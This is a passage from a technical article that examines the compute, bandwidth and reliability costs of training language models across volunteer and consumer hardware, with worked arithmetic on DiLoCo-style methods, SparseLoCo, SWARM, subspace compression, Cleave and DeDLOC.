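INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Meta's first Llama models, also trained on about 1 trillion tokens, scored 35.1% with 7 billion parameters and 46.9% with 13 billion. These scores show that the training worked, but they cannot be used to calculate how much compute the method wasted. Prime Intellect did not train an equivalent model in a single data centre for comparison, and different training data can easily move MMLU scores by several points.

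### Covenant-72B and the largest changes

Most of a model's parameters change very little in one round, so a node can send only the largest changes. The biggest run to rely on this is Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The run used SparseLoCo, a method that builds on DiLoCo's 30 local steps (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026).

1. Each node divides its changes into blocks of 4,096 and keeps only the 64 largest in each block.
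2. It rounds each of these to 2 bits and adds 12 bits to record its position in the block.
3. It stores whatever it didn't send and adds 95% of that to the next round's changes. Engineers call this error feedback.

One block therefore takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits, down from 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, which is 146 times smaller.

Error feedback keeps small, steady changes from being lost. Suppose a parameter should move by 0.3 in every round, but only changes of at least 1 rank in the top 64. After the first round, the node has stored 0.3. After the second it has 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.585, and after the third 0.86. In the fourth round the total reaches 1.11, and the node sends it.

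Anybody could join the run, and participants were paid in a cryptocurrency token, but each needed at least eight B200 GPUs, which ruled out home PCs. At most 20 participants contributed to each round, with an average of 16.9, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. The work was done on hosted data-centre servers, as it was for INTELLECT-1.

Lidin and colleagues report that each round consisted of 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of exchange, so the GPUs were computing 94.5% of the time. They give the connection speeds as at most 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, but at those speeds the exchange would take much longer than 70 seconds. By the arithmetic above, one participant's compressed update is about 2 gigabytes, so uploading it would take 143 seconds and downloading the updates of 19 others about ten minutes. The GPUs would then be computing only about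 62% of the time. The reported exchange time would roughly fit if the speeds were in megabytes per second, which is eight times as fast.

Waiting accounts for only part of the lost computing capacity. In each round, a participant processed 30 batches of 192 passages, each 2,048 tokens long. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so this came to about 5.1 × 10¹⁸ operations in a little over 21 minutes. Eight B200s could do about 4.5 times as many in that time. Utilisation was therefore about 22%, compared with 36% for INTELLECT-1, and was even lower for participants with more than eight GPUs.

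SparseLoCo's savings also shrink as the group grows. In ordinary averaging, a node receives about twice the model's size in data, however many other nodes there are. With SparseLoCo, different nodes pick different parameters, so each node downloads everyone's update separately. With 20 participants, each node downloaded about 37 gigabytes per round, against 576 for ordinary averaging of 32-bit numbers, a saving of about 15 times, not 146. With about 300 participants, there would be no saving on downloads unless some machine added up the updates first.

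The finished model did about as well as centrally trained models of its size from 2023 and 2024. On MMLU it scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 65.5% for K2, a 65-billion-parameter model from the LLM360 project. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, it scored 80.6%, behind Llama 2 at 84.3% and K2 at 82.9%. Llama 2 was trained on nearly twice as many tokens, and K2 on about a quarter more. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that data, token counts and training recipes all differed, so the comparison can't give a precise learning efficiency, but it does rule out a very large loss of efficiency at about 17 copies.

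### Exchanging in the background

Nodes can also keep training while they exchange data. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), a later DiLoCo paper from Douillard's group, they exchange one part of the model at a time. According to Epoch AI, this method and 4-bit rounding together reduce the bandwidth needed to about a hundredth of that for ordinary data parallelism.

Exchanging data in the background during INTELLECT-1's 38 minutes of computing could have eliminated nearly all of the 7-minute wait. Epoch AI calculates that the same connections could then have supported a model about 2.7 times as large. This is less than the roughly fivefold ratio of computing time to waiting time because a larger model would normally train on a larger cluster, which would finish each round sooner and leave less time for the exchange.

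Nodes that synchronise in the background apply each other's changes late, which can make the model worse. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a background version with 100 local steps reached a perplexity of 19.42, against 18.65 for DiLoCo with the nodes waiting (lower is better). With 1,000 local steps the gap was smaller, 28.65 against 28.17. A node on a slow connection would probably gain more from not waiting than it would lose from this modest drop in quality.

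The SPARTA method does not use rounds. As *AsyncMesh* (2026) describes it, the nodes average a small random subset of the parameters, for example 5%, after each local step. The subset changes every time, so each parameter is averaged about once every 20 steps, and traffic falls by a factor of 20. If the nodes did this only once every 20 steps, traffic would fall by a factor of 400.

AsyncSPARTA averages parameters in the background while each node keeps training. Overwriting a node's parameters with the average when it arrives would erase the training steps taken in the meantime, so the node instead adds the difference between the average and its own value from when the exchange began. For example, if a parameter was 1.00 when the exchange began, the average over all nodes is 1.04, and local training has since moved the parameter to 1.03, the node adds 0.04 and continues from 1.07.

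This is the family of methods that has been used on gaming cards. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) used it to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 330 contributed machines. These were mostly consumer GPUs on ordinary internet connections, and the training ran at 63% of the efficiency of a data-centre baseline. The model was split into seven stages of about 1.2 billion parameters, and each machine held and averaged only one. At 200 megabits per second, averaging a whole stage in 32-bit numbers would take about six and a half minutes, while averaging 5% of it takes about 20 seconds.

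The table compares these methods for a model with 10 billion parameters on a home connection that uploads at 60 megabits per second. The last column averages each exchange over the training steps between exchanges.

| Method | Reduction in data sent | Upload time per training step |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging every step, 32 bits | 1 | 3 hours |
| 5% of parameters every step | 20 | 9 minutes |
| 100 local steps | 100 | 107 seconds |
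| 100 local steps, 8 bits | 400 | 27 seconds |
| 5% of parameters every 20 steps | 400 | 27 seconds |
| 500 local steps, 8 bits | 2,000 | 5 seconds |
| SparseLoCo, 30 local steps | 8,800 | 1.2 seconds |

For SparseLoCo, downloading the updates of 19 other nodes would add nearly 3 seconds per step on a 500-megabit connection.

A 27-second upload matters less the more slowly a node computes. INTELLECT-1's servers, each with eight H100s, took about 23 seconds per step, so the upload would more than double the time. An RTX 4090 is about 48 times slower than such a server and would need 18 minutes for the same step, if the model fitted into its memory. The upload would then add only 2%, so traffic is no longer the main obstacle for gaming cards. But it takes 48 cards to replace one server, and if every card trains its own copy, the run has 48 times as many copies.

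### What many copies cost

Charles and colleagues, a team at Google, measured how much worse a model turns out when its training is split between copies. They trained models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using one, two, four or eight copies that each took 30 local steps between synchronisations. Every version of a model trained on the same total number of tokens, so all used the same compute. With eight copies, the loss was higher than in ordinary training by 3.9% for the smallest model and 1.1% for the 2.4-billion one. At 10 billion parameters, two copies did very slightly better than ordinary training and four did 0.3% worse.

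Making up for a 1% higher loss takes about 23% more compute, because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. Charles and colleagues found that loss is proportional to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of parameters. They used 20 training tokens per parameter, so compute grows with N². Making up for a loss r times as high therefore takes about r²¹ times the compute, since 2 / 0.0953 is 21. With eight copies of a 2.4-billion-parameter model, the loss was 1.1% higher. Making up for that takes about 1.25 times the compute, which is a learning efficiency of 0.8.

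Epoch AI estimates from the same experiments that going from one copy to eight takes about 1.5 times the compute, a learning efficiency of about 0.67. The evidence for large models is more encouraging. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), eight copies matched ordinary training on benchmark tests at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters.

A network of home machines would need far more than eight copies, and until 2026 there was little evidence about training with that many. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) tested up to 128 copies in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, and note that earlier studies stopped at about 16 to 20. They also tested IsoLoCo, a variant of DiLoCo that evens out the averaged change so that a few strong directions don't dominate it. Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026), in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, tried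 up to 96 copies and compared the algorithms that nodes use for their local steps. Both teams used small models and kept the total number of tokens fixed. The table converts their results with the rule above, and its last column extends Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 per factor of eight to the same number of copies.

| Experiment | Copies | Rise in loss | Extra compute | Epoch AI's curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
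| Horoi and colleagues, 178 million parameters, DiLoCo | 128 | 16.5% | 25× | 2.6× |
| Same model, IsoLoCo | 128 | 9.7% | 7× | 2.6× |
| Horoi and colleagues, 512 million parameters, DiLoCo | 64 | 8.7% | 6× | 2.3× |
| Same model, IsoLoCo | 64 | 3.2% | 1.9× | 2.3× |
| Belilovsky and colleagues, 512 million parameters, AdamW | 96 | 12% | 10× | 2.4× |
| Same model, SPlus | 96 | 2.1% | 1.5× | 2.4× |

The conversion is rough, because the two teams used different training data from Charles and colleagues. Still, standard DiLoCo clearly loses much more at around 100 copies than Epoch AI's curve predicts, at least on small models, while the best new methods lose about as much as the curve predicts or less. The last row is a little flattering, because SPlus, the algorithm in that row, also did worse than a rival called SOAP in ordinary training. The loss with 96 copies was 3.9% higher than in the best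 ordinary run of the same experiment, which comes to about 2.2 times the compute.

Belilovsky and colleagues found that drift between the copies is not the main cause of the increase in loss, so averaging more often helps little. With 64 copies of the 178-million-parameter model, AdamW's loss was 11% above its ordinary baseline when the copies averaged every 30 steps, and still almost 10% above it when they averaged after every step.

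The larger cause is that each node transforms its own gradient before the averaging. As an extreme case, suppose the training algorithm keeps only the sign of each gradient, and two nodes compute gradients of +3 and −1 for the same parameter. Ordinary training averages them first, gets +1 and takes a step. If each node transforms first, the results are +1 and −1, which average to zero, and the parameter doesn't move. AdamW is less crude but has the same weakness. The problem grows with the number of copies, because each copy gets a smaller share of the batch and computes a noisier gradient. In the run with 96 copies, a step covered about 2 million tokens, or about ten passages per copy. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) derives a version of this result for a simpler algorithm, in which several copies produce noisier updates than one when the total batch is fixed.

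SPlus does better because, before taking signs, it rotates each layer's gradient into directions in which the noise is nearly independent, so no single noisy direction dominates the average. The rotation adds arithmetic on every node but no traffic.

Other fixes do increase traffic. *SPICE* (2026) tests nodes that exchange 3.125% of their parameters with each of a few partners rather than with the whole group. Going from 8 copies to 128 raised the loss of a 134-million-parameter model by 10.3% when each node had four partners, but by only 1.3% when the number of partners grew to 64, half the number of copies. However, exchanging 3.125% with each of 64 partners adds up to twice the size of the model, as much traffic as averaging all of it.

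### Ten thousand copies

Epoch AI extends its curve to 10,000 nodes and estimates that training at that scale would need about 6 times the compute of centralised training. The curve multiplies compute by 1.5 for each eightfold increase in nodes, and 10,000 is about 8 to the power of 4.4, so the multiple is 1.5 to the power of 4.4, or about 6. Epoch AI calls this a naive estimate, and there are good reasons to think it could be too high or too low.

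The curve is fitted to runs with at most eight copies, so using it at 10,000 copies means extrapolating by a factor of more than a thousand. Charles and colleagues fitted a formula for loss that includes a power of the number of copies, and extending it directly gives about 9 times the compute at 10,000 copies. They also tried other formulas, and the one that best predicted the loss of their largest tuned model has the number of copies in the exponent of model size. That formula gives absurd values at 10,000 copies, and runs with at most eight copies can't show which formula is right.

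The batch size also limits how many copies can usefully train at once. If 10,000 copies shared the 2 million tokens per step that Belilovsky and colleagues used, each would get about 200 tokens, a tenth of a 2,048-token passage. Even with DeepSeek-V3's batch of 63 million tokens, each copy would get about three passages. The operator could enlarge the batch, and DiLoCo tolerates large batches better than ordinary training does, but beyond some size a larger batch makes each token less useful.

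However, Charles et al. and Belilovsky et al. both found that the penalty shrinks as models grow. SPlus with 64 copies lost 3.1% at 178 million parameters and 1.4% at 512 million. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* is an exception. In its experiments, DiLoCo sometimes slightly beat ordinary training at 160 million parameters but trailed it at 600 million. The two models trained on different text, which may explain part of the difference. Nobody has published a comparable test with 100 copies of a model with tens of billions of parameters, and the loss there could be much smaller than in the table.

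An idle RTX 4090 needs to turn about 7.5% of its spec-sheet speed into useful training to match a rented H100 on cost. At a learning efficiency of one sixth, it would have to run training arithmetic at 45% of its spec-sheet speed, which is more than INTELLECT-1's servers managed even with no communication. With the 2.2-fold penalty measured for 96 copies, 17% would be enough.

A volunteer network has a strong reason to keep the number of copies down, which it can do by splitting each copy across several machines. Gaming cards have to share larger models this way anyway, because 10 billion parameters at 16 bits fill 20 of a 4090's 24 gigabytes before training has stored any activations. Pluralis-8B was split into seven stages, so all 330 contributors together would have held about 47 copies of each stage, instead of 330 copies of the whole model.

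## Splitting a model across devices too small to hold it

Splitting each copy of a model across several machines requires them to exchange data at every training step. Over a home connection, this exchange can be so slow that the processors are idle almost all the time.

### What fits on a phone or a laptop

Xue and colleagues calculated that training the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 128 passages of 1,024 tokens at once takes about 1.5 terabytes of memory. The parameters take 24 gigabytes, the training algorithm's records of past gradients take 95, and the activations kept for the backward pass take 1.4 terabytes. A phone app can typically use 512 megabytes, even on a phone advertised with 8 to 12 gigabytes. A laptop sold with 32 or 64 gigabytes often has 10 or less free while other programs are running.

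The activations are the easiest part to shrink. They take about 11 gigabytes per passage, so a machine can process one passage at a time, discard most of the activations and recompute them during the backward pass. The rest is harder to shrink. Xue and colleagues count 16 bytes per parameter, including gradients, or 208 gigabytes before any activations. The model has 40 layers, so each layer needs about 5.2 gigabytes. A laptop could hold one layer with some room for activations, and a phone could hold about a tenth of a layer.

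They also calculated the least memory each device needs for each way of dividing the work. With 128 full copies of the model, each training on one passage, a device needs 128 gigabytes. Splitting the layers into 32 stages reduces this to 48 gigabytes, and combining the two methods over about 4,000 devices reduces it to 3 gigabytes. Only splitting individual layers as well, over more than 8,000 devices, makes the requirement low enough for a phone, between 64 megabytes and 1 gigabyte.

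### Sending activations from home to home

A gaming card can hold several layers, so pipeline parallelism is enough for it. In Agora, the system that trained Pluralis-8B, programs called trainers send each passage through the model's seven stages. A trainer needs no GPU. It sends the passage to a node holding the first stage, receives the activations, forwards them to a node holding the second, and continues until the last stage computes the loss. Gradients then travel the same route in reverse. Contributors could hold only the five middle stages, and Pluralis Research, the company behind the run, kept the first and last on its own cloud machines.

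Pluralis-8B represents each token with 5,120 numbers (the model's width), and its passages are 4,096 tokens long. One block of activations is therefore 4,096 × 5,120 numbers, or 671 megabits at 32 bits each. Avraham and colleagues planned for connections of 200 megabits per second, at which sending the block would take 3.4 seconds.

For each passage, a node uploads two such blocks, the activations on the forward pass and the gradients on the backward pass. It downloads three, because it keeps nothing between passes and the trainer has to send the same input again. The downloads alone would take 10 seconds. An RTX 4090 running at 40% of its spec-sheet speed would finish the arithmetic for a stage of 1.2 billion parameters in about 0.6 seconds, so it would be idle 94% of the time. Its overall utilisation would be about 2.4%, about a third of the 7.5% that an otherwise idle 4090 needs to match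 a rented H100 on cost.

### SWARM and the square-cube law

Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) argued in *SWARM Parallelism* that communication becomes less of a bottleneck as models get wider. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ operations, but sending one means transferring only n² numbers, a relationship they call the square-cube law. In a language model, the arithmetic per token in a layer grows roughly with the square of the width, while the activations per token grow only in proportion to it. A model twice as wide therefore needs about half the bandwidth for each unit of arithmetic.

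They checked this on servers with one V100 each, joined by 500-megabit-per-second links, with one layer on each server. The GPUs were busy 18% of the time with a model of width 768, 32% at width 4,096, and 82% at width 12,288, the width of GPT-3. With a 100-millisecond round trip, roughly the delay between continents, these figures fell to 3%, 15% and 60%, so the narrowest model lost the largest share of its GPU use.

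The law assumes that each machine holds the same number of layers however wide they are, so a machine's share of the model must grow with the square of the width. A gaming card soon runs out of memory. For a card that holds P parameters of a model of width d, the upload speed that keeps it busy is:

upload speed = (2 × 32 × d) × (operations per second) / (8 × P)

The first bracket is the number of bits the card uploads per token, at 32 bits per number. The 8 is the number of operations per parameter per token, the usual six plus two for recomputing activations. The table applies the formula to an RTX 4090 running at 40% of its spec-sheet speed, with ordinary layers of about 12d² parameters.

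| Width | Layers on the card | Parameters on the card | Upload speed needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,120 | 1 | 0.3 billion | 8.6 Gbit/s |
| 5,120 | 4 | 1.3 billion | 2.1 Gbit/s |
| 12,288 | 1 | 1.8 billion | 3.6 Gbit/s |
| 12,288 | 4 | 7.2 billion | 0.9 Gbit/s |

At a fixed number of layers, the wider model needs less bandwidth, as the law predicts. But the model in the last row doesn't fit on the card, since its parameters and gradients would fill 29 gigabytes even at 16 bits. Once the memory is full, P stops growing, and a wider model needs more bandwidth. Even the best row needs 15 times the upload bandwidth of a typical home connection.

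Ryabinin and colleagues reduced the memory needed in their largest run by making 16 consecutive layers share the same parameters, so a node did 16 layers' worth of arithmetic while storing only one. Their model had 1 billion parameters but needed as much arithmetic as one with 13 billion. They also rounded activations to 8 bits. The run used 400 T4s, low-power data-centre GPUs with about 40% of a 4090's speed, rented as cloud machines that the provider could take back at any time. The T4s reached 92% of the throughput they would have had with a perfect network, compared with 46% when the layers didn't share parameters.

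Keeping a T4 fully busy took about 320 megabits per second of upload and 400 of download, plus roughly another 100 in total for averaging and other traffic. The method worked on cheap cloud servers, but a typical home connection, which uploads at 60 megabits per second, could not have kept even these slow GPUs fully busy.

### Subspace networks

A 100-fold cut in traffic would be enough. With data parallelism, a node can hold back most of its changes and send them later, but activations don't allow this, because every later layer builds on them and an error in one can grow as it passes through the rest. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) tried sending only the largest activations, rounding them, and approximating them with smaller matrices, but the models failed to learn at 100-fold compression. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline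 Parallelism* (2026) lists other attempts, including sending only the changes in activations.

Ramasinghe and colleagues of Pluralis Research instead changed the model so that there is less to send between devices. Their method relies on the way each layer of a transformer, the usual design for language models, adds to a running vector for each token.

1. Before training, every node receives the same small set of directions in the space of these vectors. In the main tests there were 40 directions for a width of 4,096.
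2. Each layer may add only combinations of those 40 directions. However many layers have run, the sum of their additions is still a combination of the same 40, so 40 coordinates describe it exactly.
3. The running vector also includes the token's starting vector, which uses all 4,096 dimensions. Every node stores a fixed table of starting vectors, so the sender can subtract the right one.
4. The sender transmits the 40 coordinates. The receiver rebuilds the sum from them and adds the starting vector back.
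5. Gradients need only 40 coordinates too, because the earlier layers can't write in any other direction.

Suppose the width is 4 and there is one shared direction, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A token starts as (1, 0, 2, 1). One layer adds twice the direction and the next adds four times it, so the running vector becomes (4, 3, 5, 4). The sender subtracts the starting vector, which leaves (3, 3, 3, 3), or six times the direction. It sends 6, and the receiver recovers all four numbers exactly.

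Unlike in an ordinary model, each layer can write in only about 1% of the running vector's directions, though it can still read the whole vector. Ramasinghe and colleagues argue that this does little harm because ordinary models move towards the same restriction on their own. They trained an unrestricted model with 2 billion parameters and found that its layers' output matrices came to rely on fewer and fewer directions.

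Agora goes further and stores the output matrices only in their narrow form. In a typical Llama-style layer, these matrices hold about 30% of the parameters, so the change also saves memory and arithmetic.

In one test, a restricted model with 2 billion parameters trained at 592 tokens per second over simulated links of 80 megabits per second, almost as fast as an ordinary model with data-centre links (603). The ordinary model trained at only 36 tokens per second on the slow links. After 12 hours, the restricted model's perplexity on text from Wikipedia was 23.01, against 23.08 for the ordinary model in the data centre. These scores are weak evidence about quality, because 12 hours at that speed is only about 26 million tokens, far too few to train a model of this size.

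A longer run is better evidence. Ramasinghe and colleagues trained a 640-million-parameter model on 12 billion tokens, close to the amount usually recommended for its size. It reached a perplexity of 12.53, against 12.61 for the unrestricted version, so the restriction does not appear to reduce learning efficiency at that size. They also ran an 8-billion-parameter model on 64 cloud GPUs in four regions, with links as slow as 60 megabits per second. It trained about as fast as the same model in a single region, and 13 times as fast as without compression.

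Avraham and colleagues found that storing the narrow matrices did not slow learning in a 1-billion-parameter model and made its gradients steadier. That model used 40 directions at a width of 2,048, which compressed its activations about 51-fold. Pluralis-8B used about 51 directions at a width of 5,120, which compressed its activations about 100-fold, or about twice as much. It finished with a slightly worse loss than a centrally trained reference, but that gap also reflects infrequent averaging and nodes joining and leaving, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the restriction.

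With 100-fold compression, a 671-megabit block shrinks to 6.7 megabits and crosses a 200-megabit-per-second link in about 0.03 seconds. The upload speed needed in the second row of the table falls from 2.1 gigabits per second to 21 megabits, which most home connections can manage. But contributors to Pluralis-8B needed 200 megabits per second and a round-trip time of at most 80 milliseconds. By Avraham and colleagues' own worst-case estimate, activations took about 40 megabits per second of this. Averaging the copies of each stage took another 73 or 146, depending on the number format, in bursts of about 10 seconds. Averaging was the main reason the requirement would have excluded a typical home connection.

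Compression does not reduce network delay. A passage makes one round trip between trainer and node per stage in the forward pass and another in the backward pass, so with 80-millisecond round trips the seven stages add about 1.1 seconds of waiting. Avraham and colleagues ran many trainers at once so that a node always had other passages to work on during the wait. In the live run, delay and GPU speed limited throughput, and bandwidth above the entry requirement made no difference.

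### Learning@home's experts

An older proposal was to build the model from parts that can be skipped when they are unavailable. *Learning@home* (Riabinin and Gusev, 2020), an earlier version of the paper that compared 100,000 desktops with a $250 million cluster, used a mixture of experts. Each layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and each input passes through only a few of them. Each volunteer's computer holds some of the experts, so a new volunteer can enlarge the model without adding work to each input.

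A small gating function chooses the experts. Scoring each of a million experts would be slow, so Riabinin and Gusev arranged them in a grid. With a 1,000-by-1,000 grid, the gating function computes 1,000 row scores and 1,000 column scores, and an expert's score is the sum of its row and column scores. The trainer then looks up which computers hold the highest-scoring experts in a directory spread across all the participants. Finding the top four took 0.3 seconds with 100 machines in the directory and 0.8 seconds with 10,000. If an expert fails to respond, the layer averages the outputs of the others.

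Slow connections mean many batches are in progress at once, which makes gradients stale. Riabinin and Gusev expected staleness to matter less in a mixture of experts, since two inputs usually go to different experts and so update different parameters. They tested this on handwritten digits, with an average delay of one second per batch. The delay slowed every model's learning but hurt the largest mixtures least. In a small language model with 256 experts, making 10% of requests fail improved the results, probably because the random failures kept the model from memorising its small training set.

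None of these tests used volunteers' computers. The largest hardware test of training speed used four gaming cards with artificial delays, and a second used three old cloud GPUs in different regions. In both, the design kept its throughput at delays that badly slowed an ordinary pipeline. But it did not reduce the size of the activations, and the SWARM paper, which shares an author with the paper on this design, later put the bandwidth it needs at 1 gigabit per second or more. Agora uses the same division into trainers, a shared directory, and nodes that do the arithmetic.

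### Cleave's central server

These methods give each device at least an expert or a whole layer. Cleave, which Xue and colleagues propose for laptops and phones, instead divides individual matrix multiplications. A central server holds the entire model and sends out the work piece by piece.

1. The server takes the next multiplication, for example activations A times parameters B.
2. It sends each device some rows of A and some columns of B.
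3. The device multiplies every row by every column and returns one number for each pair.
4. The server assembles the results, does the small amount of other arithmetic itself and moves on.

A device downloads four rows and four columns of 4,096 numbers, about 65 kilobytes, and uploads 16 results, which take 32 bytes. This suits home connections, which usually download 2 to 10 times faster than they upload. The server can also choose pieces to fit any memory limit. In one simulation of the 13-billion-parameter model, a device needed 267 megabytes. The result is the same as in ordinary training apart from rounding, so Cleave loses no learning efficiency. When a device drops out, others can redo its small piece.

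Xue and colleagues report that Cleave matches a cloud GPU, but they tested it only in simulation, not on real phones or laptops. In their simulations, 512 devices train a 13-billion-parameter model at 16.6 seconds per batch, while a single A100 that swaps data with its server's main memory takes 33.6 seconds. For the 70-billion-parameter version, 1,024 devices take 30.4 seconds and the A100 takes 180.8.

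The 16.6-second figure can't be right. The calculation behind it gives each device ten rows and ten columns, so 512 devices return 51,200 numbers. The full result of one such multiplication has 131,072 × 5,120 entries, or about 671 million, roughly 13,000 times as many.

To cover a whole matrix multiplication, each device would need about 1,145 rows and 1,145 columns. Downloading these 23 megabytes would take 0.43 seconds at the median speed that Xue and colleagues assume. The arithmetic would take about 2 milliseconds, so the processor would be busy 0.5% of the time. Each batch needs 240 multiplications, which would take over 100 seconds unless devices can reuse pieces they already hold, and the backward pass would add more. Elsewhere, Xue and colleagues give 60 to 120 seconds per batch, and another of their tables gives 1,037 seconds with 1,024 devices. At any of these speeds, hundreds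 of devices would be slower than one A100.

The server also has to be powerful. In the simulation, it has 128 processor cores and a 200-gigabit-per-second network connection. It stores the parameters, updates them after every batch, and keeps the activations for the backward pass. The activations take up 1.4 terabytes unless the server processes the batch in smaller portions.

Xue and colleagues price this role at $4.46 an hour, about a fifth of the $21.96 that Amazon charges for eight A100s, but that price is for a machine with 64 virtual processors and 256 gigabytes of memory. Even if the 16.6-second figure were correct, the devices would replace only about two A100s, which rent for $3.58 an hour at the price quoted earlier.

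The price also leaves out charges for outgoing data. A connection running at 200 gigabits per second sends 90 terabytes an hour, which costs about $4,500 at Amazon's lowest list price of 5 cents per gigabyte. Cleave therefore makes financial sense only for an organisation that already has such a connection, and even then the devices would spend nearly all their time waiting for data.

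## Unequal machines that come and go

Training in a data centre uses identical processors that stay available for the whole run. Volunteers' computers can differ in speed by a factor of 30, and their owners can switch them off at any time. Recent systems are good at limiting the resulting losses. The overhead of joining a run is harder to avoid, and it matters most for a computer that is free only at night.

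### The slowest machine

In synchronous training, every node must finish the current step before any node can start the next. Suppose a phone, a laptop and an RTX 4090 each train a copy of a small model, and one step takes 1,970 trillion operations in total. Xue and colleagues give a speed of about 5 TFLOP/s for phones, and the laptop and RTX 4090 speeds are those given earlier. The table compares splitting the work equally with splitting it in proportion to speed.

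| | Phone | Laptop | RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spec-sheet speed (TFLOP/s) | 5 | 27 | 165 |
| Time for a third of the work | 131 s | 24 s | 4 s |
| Share of that step spent computing | 100% | 19% | 3% |
| Proportional share of the work | 2.5% | 13.7% | 83.8% |
| Time for the proportional share | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s |

With equal shares, the step takes 131 seconds. The 4090 alone would take 12 seconds, so the two extra devices make training 11 times slower. With proportional shares, all three finish in 10 seconds, only two seconds sooner than the 4090 alone.

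A pipeline runs at the pace of its slowest stage. If each device holds a third of the layers, every passage has to go through the phone, and the 4090 is again busy 3% of the time. Adding a second 4090 to the first one's stage would not help. To speed up the pipeline, the operator would have to give the phone fewer layers or put about 33 phones on its stage.

Xue and colleagues simulated 32 devices, 20% of which were ten times slower than the rest. Two older systems that did not adjust for slow devices took ten times as long per batch. The slow devices reduced the group's total speed by only 18%, so a perfect division of the work would have taken about 1.2 times as long. Cleave gave slow devices less work or none, and came within 5% of the perfect division on average. That result depends on how each system divides the work, so it is more believable than Cleave's simulated training speeds.

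### Software, number formats and firewalls

Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026), a university group separate from the team that trained Puro-2B, describe other ways machines can differ in *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*. A training algorithm built for version 12.2 of CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, may fail on a machine with version 11.7. Machines may also use different number formats, and mixing them can corrupt an average without an error message. For example, BF16 can represent a gradient of 10⁻⁹, but the older 16-bit format, FP16, rounds it to zero. If one machine using each format computes that gradient, the average is half what it should be.

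Many machines are also hard to reach. University firewalls block incoming connections, and a home router usually has one internet address for all the devices behind it, so an outside machine can't contact a particular PC directly. Luo and colleagues first planned a pipeline across several universities, but gave it up because the sites would have had to connect to one another. Instead, each site trains for a fixed time, such as 10 minutes, then sends its changes over an outgoing connection to a server on Amazon's cloud. The server averages the changes and returns the new model. Fast machines do more training steps in the fixed time instead of waiting for slow ones.

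They tested this on GPT-2 Medium, a small language model, with H100s at one university and RTX 3090s at another. The loss fell faster than with three rival methods. DiLoCo, run with its recommended settings, failed to train the model. A DiLoCo-style method worked in the much larger INTELLECT-1 run, on identical servers, so the failure probably came more from using untuned settings on unequal machines than from the method itself.

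A central server gets round firewalls, but its traffic can cost more than the volunteers' electricity. Suppose 1,000 home PCs, each with a 4090 graphics card, train a model with 1 billion parameters and synchronise every 20 minutes, the interval Luo and colleagues used for a model of that size. Even if the server sends each parameter as an 8-bit number, it sends out 1,000 gigabytes per round. At Amazon's price of 5 cents per gigabyte, that costs $150 an hour, while the PCs use about $100 of electricity an hour. A host that doesn't charge by the gigabyte would avoid most of the traffic cost.

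### How often somebody leaves

If each device has a 1% chance of leaving in any hour, a group of 128 loses 1.28 devices an hour, or one every 47 minutes. With 1,024 devices, one leaves every 6 minutes, and with 10,000, one every 36 seconds.

Xue and colleagues call a departure rate of 1% an hour conservative. The public run that trained Pluralis-8B suggests that it is about right for committed contributors. Avraham and colleagues counted 669 joins and 607 departures in that run, including machines that left and came back. With about 61 contributors present at a time for roughly 34 days, about 1.2% left each hour, and the average stay was about 80 hours. But the median contributed machine had 504 gigabytes of main memory, far more than a home PC, so many were probably servers. Laptops that join for an eight-hour night have a departure rate of 12.5% an hour. Among 1,024 of them, one would leave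 every 28 seconds on average, though in practice most would leave together in the morning.

Data centres have failures too, but far fewer per processor. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model, which used 16,384 GPUs and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Data-centre software usually deals with an interruption by restarting from the last saved copy of the model. If 1% of machines dropped out each hour, a group of 16,384 home machines would lose one every 22 seconds, and the run would spend all its time restarting.

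Cleave divides the work into small pieces, so less has to be recomputed when a device leaves. In a simulation of 256 devices training a 13-billion-parameter model, systems that had to recompute a whole layer took about 50 seconds to recover from a departure, and Cleave recovered at least 100 times faster. With 1,000 devices and a batch every 60 seconds, Xue and colleagues estimate that departures reduce the throughput of the older systems by about 14% and Cleave's by less than 0.3%. They also say that re-planning the work after a departure takes "seconds", which is hard to reconcile with a recovery time of half a second. Even at five seconds per departure, Cleave's loss would be about 1.4%.

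### DeDLOC and a Bengali language model

By 2021, volunteers had trained a real model under these conditions using DeDLOC, a system described in *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021). Each device computes gradients at its own pace until the group has processed a set number of examples. The devices then average their gradients and update the model once. Faster devices contribute more examples, but the result is mathematically the same as ordinary training with a large batch, so unequal speeds don't lower learning efficiency.

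DeDLOC also recalculates, about twice a minute, which devices should compute gradients and which should average them, so a PC with a good connection but no GPU can still be useful. With eight fast connections and 16 slow ones, averaging took 2.96 seconds, compared with 5.69 seconds when every machine had an equal role. If two home machines can't reach each other, a third helps them open a connection or passes the data on.

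To test part-time machines, Diskin and colleagues rented 16 T4 GPUs and limited their connections to between 50 and 200 megabits per second. Training ran about 2.5 times slower than on the same GPUs with data-centre links. They then balanced the load, added four machines without GPUs, and added eight more T4s that worked eight hours on and eight hours off. This raised the speed to 74% of that of the 16 well-connected GPUs. Because the part-time GPUs increased the average number of GPUs by a quarter, each GPU-hour achieved about 59% as much as it did with data-centre links.

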